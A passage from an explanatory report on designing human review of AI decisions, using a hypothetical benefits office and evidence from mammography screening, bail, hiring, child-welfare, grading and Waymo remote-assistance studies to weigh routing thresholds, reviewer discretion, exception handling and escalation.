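Some of the 120 errors that remain in the automatic decisions are in claims just below the threshold. The office could have these claims reviewed by lowering the threshold and paying for more reviews. The other errors are in claims where the AI was confident and wrong. For example, if the AI misreads a monthly income of 1,300 on a scanned payslip as 13,000, the claimant appears to be far over the limit. The estimated chance of error may then be well under 1%, and the office could not afford a threshold low enough to send the claim to a person.

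Chow's rule assumes the estimates of error are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a different threshold for each class of answer. The office could set one for approvals and another for refusals. That would help if the AI is overconfident mainly about refusals, but it wouldn't catch the misread payslip.

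Another reason the EDPS gives for not counting on a handover is that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence, particularly in situations their designers did not foresee. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which one of the British NHS's services used to assess patients and advise them on what to do next. According to the EDPS, the checker sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Patients who were wrongly reassured had no reason to see a doctor, so no doctor had a chance to correct the mistake.

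The EDPS wants systems to check whether the conditions for doing the task reliably are met. This check is more useful if it doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. A rule that sends a claim to a reviewer whenever income has more than doubled since the previous claim would catch the misread payslip however certain the AI was. But someone has to think of the rule first, so fixed rules work best against errors the office has already seen.

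The random share is there to catch new kinds of error. If caseworkers see only doubtful claims, the office could misread payslips for years and find out only through complaints. But random reviews find fewer errors. If the office gives 100 of its 1,200 reviews to claims picked at random from those below the threshold, it can expect to find one or two errors, while the 100 least doubtful referrals they replace would have contained about 11. The office gives up those corrections to check its estimate that 1.36% of claims below the threshold contain errors, and it would need a sample much larger than 100 to measure so low a rate well.

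### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening provides better evidence on routing than public administration does. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

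*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The supplier had calibrated the system to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% received a 10. An office that sets its threshold to produce a certain number of referrals should likewise expect the actual number to differ. The AI produced no score for 0.7% of examinations, and the trial's rule was to give unprocessed examinations the standard reading. A benefits office needs a similar default so that a software fault doesn't lead to an automatic decision.

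Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other group, a 29% higher rate per woman screened. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

To find out what screening missed, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screening that did not detect them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers as 82 and 93 and describes this as 12% fewer. The trial does not show that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the ratio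 of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These are good results for routing, but routing was only part of what changed. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with risk scores of 8 or more, and radiologists could see the score as they read. The researchers intended the score to make radiologists more ready to suspect cancer in high-risk images and slower to suspect it in low-risk ones. The trial's results do not separate the effect of this help from the effect of moving second readings to where they were most useful.

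The other reservation, which matters more for a benefits office, is that a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with a score of 1. MASAI therefore supports giving less human attention to cases that look safe, but provides no evidence about skipping human review of them. The radiologists also often disagreed with the AI. They were instructed to recall the women whose examinations the AI had placed in the riskiest group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women.

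*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at Norwegian mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave only 45.0% of them a score of 10, so more than half would have had a single reader under the MASAI rule. A newer version gave a 10 to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%). An upgrade can therefore improve how an AI routes the cases that people already get right without improving how it routes the ones they miss.

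But not all of those low scores were mistakes. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 68.9% of cases, they found no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight, so a second reader would probably not have helped those women.

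### When routing is itself a decision

Under the routing rule, the AI decides the claims of 8,800 people a month without a person looking at them first. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on Article 22 of the GDPR, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued that a process with adequate human involvement in general may still make solely automated decisions about some people. They also argued that when a process has several stages, it can be unclear which one is the decision, and that an automated early stage can rule out outcomes before any person is involved.

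For a claimant refused because of a misread payslip, the process was fully automatic. It does not help her that the benefits office could truthfully say experienced caseworkers spend 25 minutes on each difficult claim. The SCHUFA judgment, issued two years after the article, supports the same view because it treated a credit score as an automated decision, but it did not settle whether a routing score also counts as one.

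Not all routing should be treated as a decision about a person. Sending a claim to a caseworker who knows the overtime rules changes little for the claimant, and may help her. The argument for treating routing as a decision is strongest where the route itself has consequences, for example if referral to a fraud team stops someone's payments, or if some of the claims that nobody refers are refused.

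The office could avoid automatic refusals by letting the AI approve claims on its own but sending every proposed refusal to a person. If 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations were refusals, the same 500 hours would allow 15 minutes for each. Reviewers would have no time left to check doubtful approvals, and some of the claimants approved this way would later have to pay the money back.

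## Reviewers who exercise judgment

A discretionary reviewer costs more than other reviewers because she has to read the whole claim, even when she agrees with the AI. An office has good reason to pay for this when she has information about the claim that the AI lacks, when the rules require her to weigh one harm against another, or when the law requires a person to decide. On other claims, letting her disagree may add more errors than it removes.

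The warehouse worker's claim is an example of missing information. The AI has the payroll figure, but a caseworker can phone the employer and learn that the overtime has ended. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and contextual information that the AI lacked. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with the AI's help.

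Staff on child-abuse hotlines have to weigh the burden an investigation places on a family against the risk that a missed danger ends in a child's death (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). A model can estimate the chance that a child will need to leave home, but someone has to decide how high that chance must be to justify an investigation. An office can sometimes settle such questions in advance, as the benefits office did when it put the cost of a wrong decision at 400. Its reviewers need discretion when the answer depends on circumstances nobody could have listed beforehand, such as what losing the support would do to a particular household.

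The law sometimes requires that reviewers have discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two American cases, *Malenchik* in Indiana and *Loomis* in Wisconsin, in which state supreme courts accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing as long as judges kept discretion over how to use them. An organisation under such a rule has to give its reviewers discretion whatever the effect on the error rate, and their work must also meet whichever legal test of human involvement applies. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that people may prefer a human decision because they see it as more legitimate, which is another reason for discretion that doesn't depend on accuracy.

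### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives their main results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure means people and AI together did better than the comparison.

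| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

An office that compares its caseworkers' performance before and after it buys an AI system will therefore probably see an improvement, but it may not notice that the AI alone would have done better still. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI lost performance in decision tasks and gained it in creating content, and found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Deciding claims is a decision task, so the gains in creating content are of little relevance to a benefits office.

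More recent experiments show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers an almost entirely different set of studies. It too finds that people working with AI do better than people alone, but do not beat whichever of the two is better alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams had no advantage over teams without AI when checking whether social science research could be reproduced.

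A possible explanation is that the people in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence that people and AI did better together when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when participants also had this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies being compared also differed in other ways. Still, an office can easily tell caseworkers which of their decisions were overturned on appeal.

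### Bail judges and hiring managers

Participants in experiments often have little at stake, so evidence from real decisions matters more. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm estimated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

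Bail judges in this city have a narrow task: they must release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, and the law bars them from pursuing other aims. That makes their accuracy measurable, except that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by relying on the fact that the court assigned cases nearly at random, so the judges had similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could estimate from their cases how often such people miss court or face a new arrest. They then used these rates to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Comparing at the same release rate keeps a lenient judge from looking like a poor predictor just because she releases more people.

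On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The skilled judges, those who did better than the algorithm, had similar experience to the rest and overrode it at similar rates, so the court could not have identified them by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

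These results count against discretion, but the judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence against letting people override an algorithm based on a short report when the decision depends only on a prediction. It is weaker evidence about a caseworker who can phone an employer, or about sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

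Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, reached a similar conclusion about 445 managers at 15 firms that hired for the same simple service job. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could ignore the rating. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% less time.

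Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the managers were choosing people who were more productive while they stayed, based on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them. The study's main weakness is that it records hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. The researchers warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled work.

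### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found better judgment among call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 summarising the risk to the children in each case. If the predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the system labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into some scores. The researchers could therefore study 11,802 referrals by comparing the score workers had seen with the score they should have seen.

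Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. After investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, but they still investigated only 57% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls with that label.

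The workers did take some account of the tool. Calls that the model rated as high risk led to an investigation 58% of the time before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the records themselves, and that they had learned the job without a score. The researchers could not test these explanations because the study was retrospective, and they don't know whether newer staff would do as well.

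The hotline study shows that people with access to the original records can often notice when a score is based on wrong data. In the benefits office, a caseworker who opens the scanned payslip will see that the AI has read 1,300 as 13,000. This is consistent with the bail study, which shows that most judges could not improve on an algorithm whose data were correct.

### Teachers and the AI label

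A reviewer may miss an error in plain view because of its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The work deserved 8 in half of the vignettes and 2 in the other half, so the mark was always wrong. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

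When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differed by only 0.20 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Neither group fully corrected the marks. The average revised mark was still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, even though the fair mark was easy to deduce.

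The task isolated the effect of the label, but it was artificial, with no real student and no time pressure. Ordinary grading is more ambiguous, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or less. In a benefits office, the equivalent of a harsh mark is a wrongful refusal. If caseworkers behave like the teachers, they will let more wrongful refusals stand when the AI has proposed them, even though these errors harm claimants the most.

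### Designing the job

The teachers tended to stay close to the mark they were shown. One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the AI output. A caseworker reads the warehouse worker's file, notes that she would approve the claim because the overtime has ended, and then sees the AI's recommendation to refuse. She may change her mind, and the office can later check whether such changes usually improve decisions. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used the same order in *AI adoption by human experts*, in which 372 Danish doctors made decisions before and after they saw a diagnostic signal.

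Recording a first view takes the caseworker about a minute, and she can no longer save time by starting with the AI's answer. It may also make her less willing to change her mind. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Keeping her first view that often would be a serious loss on claims where the AI is usually right. Where caseworkers are clearly better than the AI, the office could follow the logic of Agarwal and colleagues and not show them the recommendation.

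The caseworker also needs the original documents and a way to reach the claimant. Without them, she is in the same position as the bail judges, who had little more than a report. If half of the claims need a 12-minute telephone call, contact with claimants will take more time than any other part of the job. But it is the most likely source of facts that the AI lacks, and it lets the claimant respond before the decision.

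Caseworkers should give reasons for every decision, including when they agree with the recommendation. Requiring reasons only for overrides would penalise disagreement. The reasons should be specific, such as "the employer confirmed that the overtime continues until June", rather than just "I agree with the recommendation". Writing two or three such sentences takes about 3 minutes. Some caseworkers will use stock phrases, so someone has to read a few of the reasons now and then.

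The reader should judge the reasoning, not how popular the result was. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct had hardly changed. Public scrutiny had made the judges more cautious but no more accurate.

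In serious cases, such as a refusal that could make someone lose their home, a second caseworker can review the claim without seeing the first decision. Suppose each caseworker is wrong on 5% of claims, their mistakes are independent, and a third caseworker decides when they disagree, which happens on 9.5% of claims. The share of wrong decisions then falls from 5% to about 0.7%. The extra work costs about 22 per claim. If a wrong decision costs 2,000, the second review saves about 86 per claim, well above its cost. On an ordinary claim, where a wrong decision costs 400, it saves about 17, which is less than it costs.

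In practice, the two caseworkers' mistakes are not independent, because the same document can mislead both. Even so, a second review of a grave claim is worthwhile if it prevents a little over a fifth of the first caseworker's errors.

Reviewers also need protection when they override a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for mistakes. If so, a judge who overrides it loses that protection.

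The benefits office can protect caseworkers equally whether they follow or override the AI. It can take responsibility for any decision a caseworker reaches by the proper steps, and it can require countersignatures for high-stakes claims instead of for overrides. The hotline did not treat both choices alike, since its workers needed approval to close a high-risk call but not to investigate one. Equal protection adds no time per claim, but it makes it harder to act against a poor reviewer over a single bad decision. This drawback matters because most of the bail judges overrode badly, and the office will need evidence from many decisions to find out who should have less discretion.

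### Setting the caseload

The table shows what these measures would add to the office's 500 hours of review a month if it applied them to all 1,200 referred claims and 100 of those were grave.

| Measure | Extra time | Extra hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| First view | 1 minute per claim | 20 |
| Contact with the claimant | 12 minutes on half the claims | 120 |
| Written reasons | 3 minutes per claim | 60 |
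| Second decision-maker | 25 minutes on 100 claims, plus a third opinion on about 10 | 46 |
| Total | | 246 |

The office would need 746 hours, about 50% more, at an extra cost of roughly 11,800 a month. If it adds the tasks without adding the hours, caseworkers will skip the telephone calls and shorten the reasons, and the office's discretion will be only formal. The office should therefore set the caseload according to the time a claim needs, which with 500 hours means about 800 claims instead of 1,200.

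Reviewing fewer claims also causes errors. The AI would decide the 400 claims that caseworkers no longer review, and its chance of error on each is at least 11%, compared with 5% for a caseworker. That adds at least 24 wrong decisions. Caseworkers would make about 40 errors on the 800 claims they kept, so the new measures would have to prevent more than half of those errors to reduce the total. On a fixed budget, the office should keep the full procedure for claims that depend on missing information, hardship or a legal duty, and give the other referrals a shorter review.

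### Inconsistency and bias

The main objection to discretion is that two people in the same situation may get different decisions, and that the differences may follow race or class. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that after Kentucky introduced a risk tool meant to reduce detention before trial, judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and releases did not rise overall. In Virginia, judges varied widely in whether they followed a risk tool.

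Discretion can also let irrelevant events affect a case. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A caseworker who has just dealt with a fraudulent claim might likewise be too suspicious of the next claimant.

Removing reviewers' discretion would make decisions more consistent, but it would also apply the algorithm's faults to everyone. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses preliminary data from the first randomised trial that gave judges a pretrial risk score, and suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. In Allegheny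 County, where workers kept their discretion, researchers found no sign that differences in how workers followed the tool worsened racial disparities.

Guidelines can narrow the differences between reviewers. The benefits office could tell caseworkers to average irregular overtime over three months unless the employer confirms that it will continue. Claimants with similar payslips would then get similar decisions, and caseworkers would still judge unusual circumstances. The hotline's mandatory label worked partly in this way. It raised the share of high-risk calls that workers investigated, but they could still close a call with approval. When reviewers differ in skill, a strict guideline restrains the good ones along with the bad. Such a guideline would have improved the decisions of most bail judges but worsened those of the best 10%.

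Case conferences can deal with questions that a guideline does not cover. Several caseworkers decide the same few claims separately, then meet to compare their answers and reasons. If five of them meet for an hour twice a month, the office loses 10 hours a month, or 24 reviews. None of the bail, hiring or hotline studies tested such meetings, so the case for them is mostly common sense. They should expose differences the caseworkers didn't know they had, but they won't correct a prejudice they all share. If careful caseworkers still disagree about hardship after a conference, the office can accept the difference or write a stricter rule that will give the wrong answer for some claimants.

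## Reviewers who handle exceptions

An exception handler takes over a claim that the AI has started but can't finish. Often she doesn't have to decide the whole claim, and may only need to find one missing fact so the AI can complete the rest. This takes less work than full discretionary review, but she joins every case in the middle and depends on what the system passes to her.

### One claim from referral to closure

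The warehouse worker's form lists her income as 1,450 a month. Her employer's payroll record shows 1,720, and the office's limit is 1,600. The AI recommends refusal with a 15% chance of error, which is above the referral threshold, so the claim goes to a handler.

If the only reason on the referral is "low confidence", the handler has to read the whole file to find the problem. With a more specific reason, she can see immediately that the two figures differ by 270, that the result depends on which is right, and that the higher figure comes from the March payslip. She can then supply the missing fact, decide the claim herself, ask for more evidence, or pass the claim to someone with more authority.

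She phones the employer, who confirms that the overtime has ended. She records 1,450 as the regular income, notes the call and returns the claim. The AI repeats its calculation with her figure, which is under the limit, and issues an award. If the employer had said that the overtime might resume before Christmas, she would have had no fact to enter, and would have had to judge how likely that was or pass the claim to someone authorised to make that judgment.

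If the AI refetches the payroll record when it recalculates a returned claim, it will find the same mismatch and refer the claim again. The handler's figure therefore has to replace the payroll figure for this claim, with her name and source beside it. The AI should also recheck the other facts, since the claimant may have moved house while the claim waited.

Before closing the claim, the handler records why it needed her, in this case one-off overtime in the payroll record. A single entry is of little use, but if 150 of the month's 1,200 referrals have the same cause, the office is paying handlers to work around a fault in its own process.

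### Taking over in the middle

The classic account of this handover problem is Bainbridge (1983), which draws on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* observes that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. She can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that designers have given little thought to helping her do. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from automatic control has had no such time and must act on minimal information. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, she needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

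Not all of this applies to a benefits office. A claim doesn't become unstable while the handler reads the file, and she needs no manual skill. But she lacks the background a caseworker builds up by following a claim from the start, and she doesn't see the routine claims that would show her what is normal. Bainbridge warned that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

A handler who sees only referrals gets a distorted view of the AI and of claimants. By the office's figures, the AI is wrong on 180 of the 1,200 claims it refers each month, or 15%, compared with 3% of all claims, so she sees it fail five times as often as it does overall. She may distrust it even where it is reliable, or think that most claimants have muddled papers. If randomly chosen claims replace the 100 least doubtful referrals each month, about one in twelve of the claims handlers review will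 be ordinary, which helps a little. Handlers who have never done routine work are a harder problem, and one of staffing and training.

Bainbridge also found it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Anyone writing a manual for exception handlers faces the same problem. Once the office understands a type of exception well enough to write down the answer, it can probably automate that answer, so the reviewers are left mostly with cases the manual doesn't cover.

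### Waymo's remote assistants

Driverless taxis provide the best-documented current example of the job, although the companies withhold important figures. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help vehicles remotely. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can give a vehicle information or advice but cannot drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

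Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar division. Its assistants answer requests rather than watch the cars. These requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject their advice. The closest they come to driving is using a tool that lets a senior assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training. California's April 2026 rules make the same distinction. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a remote driver needs a special permit, while a remote assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence.

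Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant, but the ratio is a poor measure of their workload, because some of the vehicles are parked and some of the assistants belong to the senior team that deals with collisions. The company's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 for each hour that an assistant works. If every ride produced one request, an assistant would have less than two minutes for each. Outsiders cannot check the actual rate of requests, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not material to understanding how well its cars drive. Even if that is right, the number is essential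 for judging whether the assistants have time to do their job.

A reviewer's answer to a single question can determine what an automated system does. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

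Senator Markey's office cited the incident as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice, and asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence had played a part. The assistant was in Michigan, so the distance to Waymo's centres in the Philippines does not explain the incident. The form of the request may matter more. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its own evidence was unclear. When one wrong answer is far more dangerous than the other, a second person should confirm it, and reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell". In Austin the car had already stopped, so waiting a few more seconds would have done little harm.

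### Exceptions that arrive together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send an assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The cars coped with the early stages of the blackout, but The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later hearing that the requests overloaded the assistants as the blackout continued into the evening.

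The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. California's new rules require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026).

More assistants would have shortened the queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo told the hearing it forecasts demand and can increase the supply of assistants. In its reply to the senator, Zoox describes another method, offering fewer robotaxis when its assistants are busy. A benefits office is less able to limit demand this way because it can't turn claimants away.

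Extra staff would not have solved the whole problem, because some robotaxis were blocking others, as a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out. Someone might have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. Suppose a payroll company sends the benefits office wrong figures for 300 claimants in one day. At 25 minutes each, the referrals would take 125 hours, a quarter of the hours budgeted for the month, and a dozen handlers might telephone the same company. The office should group referrals that share a cause and assign them to one person.

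### Money-laundering alerts

In banking, the main difficulty is that most referrals prove harmless. Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, such as a run of cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. Each alert goes to an analyst, who closes it or passes it on for investigation. She rarely learns whether she was right to close an alert, because a launderer she missed has no reason to report the mistake.

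Suppose a bank has 2,000 alerts a month, of which 100 deserve investigation. Analysts who close every alert unread are right about 1,900 of them, or 95%. Careful analysts might refer 80 of the 100 for investigation, along with 190 harmless alerts. They are right about only 1,790, or 89.5%, though they are the better analysts. A bank that judges analysts by their share of correct answers will therefore reward those who close every alert unread.

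The careful analysts' mistakes do less harm than they appear to, because another person examines whatever they pass on. About 30% of the 270 alerts that reach the investigators deserve attention, compared with 5% of the original 2,000. The analysts wrongly closed 20 of the other 1,730 alerts, so a colleague would have to reread about 87 closed alerts to find one of these.

Unlike the benefits handler, analysts can't always resolve an alert by asking the customer, because many countries forbid banks to reveal that they have reported someone. Analysts therefore depend heavily on the reason that comes with the alert. A reason such as "nine cash deposits of 9,500 in twelve days, by a customer who listed her occupation as student" gives an analyst specific facts to check, while "risk score 87" gives none.

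### Checking one figure in a loan application

Mortgage lending offers the narrowest version of the job. *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 2*, by Blue Polaris, a consultancy that builds decision systems for lenders, describes software that verifies many kinds of income automatically. When it can't verify one, it refers only that part of the income to an adjudicator. The adjudicator submits an assessment, and the system reruns the rest of the decision with the new figure. Other clients use insurance underwriters similarly, to assess a specific risk.

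Blue Polaris prefers this to asking someone to accept or reject a finished recommendation, because that person may have to answer very quickly and have no way to investigate each part. The narrow question also saves time. If 400 of the benefits office's 1,200 monthly referrals depended on a single fact, and checking it took 10 minutes instead of 25, the office would save 100 hours a month. Those hours would cover most of the telephone calls needed for a fuller review of the other claims.

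But the consultancy gives no error rates, and a narrow question can hide other mistakes. An adjudicator who sees only the tax return of a self-employed applicant won't notice if the system has misread her debts. A handler who normally checks one figure should still be able to stop the rerun and look up the other records, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could.

A lender also shouldn't describe the adjudicator as the person who decided. She supplied an input, and if the rerun ends in refusal, she may have had no authority to change that result. If so, the applicant probably received an automated decision, even though a person spent ten minutes on the case.

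### What the handler should receive

The benefits office should give the reason for every referral as a specific question that the handler can answer. Below it, a short summary should list the conflicting facts, what the AI has already tried, and what is missing. For the warehouse worker, this takes about five lines. Each fact should link to the line of the payslip or form it comes from, so the handler can check it.

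The summary should also mark every figure the AI has estimated. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI that fills in a missing payslip with last year's income creates the same danger, but one that is harder to notice.

It is less clear whether the handler should know what each answer will lead to. If she knows that 1,450 means an award and 1,720 a refusal, she may choose the figure to get the result she wants, but if she doesn't know, she may treat a serious question as trivial. The Austin incident is a reason to show her the consequences when a wrong answer could do serious harm. The office can limit the temptation to choose a figure for its result by requiring a source for every figure she enters.

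### Authority and time limits

A handler needs enough authority to resolve ordinary exceptions and a clear way to escalate the rest. At Waymo, an assistant's account gives her access only to the tools she has passed a test for, and collisions go to the senior team. An escalation ladder for the benefits office could look like this.

| Who has the claim | What she may do | Time limit | If time runs out |
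|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handler | Correct a fact, ask for evidence, decide claims without serious hardship | 5 working days | The claim moves to a senior caseworker |
| Senior caseworker | Decide hardship and conflicting evidence, start provisional support | 5 working days | The claim moves to the duty manager |
| Duty manager | Decide any claim, suspend a type of automatic decision | 2 working days | Provisional support starts and the claim stays open |

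The duty manager's power to suspend automatic decisions matters when an exception reveals a fault that affects other claims. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes the consultant Dan Leiva, who argues that people must be able to stop a process without penalty, or nobody will do it. Handlers need the same protection when they escalate. But escalation takes time. If handlers pass on 120 claims a month and each takes a senior caseworker another 40 minutes, that uses 80 hours, or 16% of the review budget.

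When the time limit on a referred claim expires, the office must never simply issue the AI's refusal. The office referred the claim because that refusal was too doubtful to use, and a week in a queue does not make it more reliable. Otherwise, referrals would become automatic refusals in a busy month without anyone having decided to change the threshold.

Waymo's system appears to work differently, since the company says the car itself resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. This is reasonable if the car has new evidence, for example that a van blocking the road has driven away. It would be much harder to defend if the car went ahead only because nobody had replied. Waymo's public figures don't separate these two cases.

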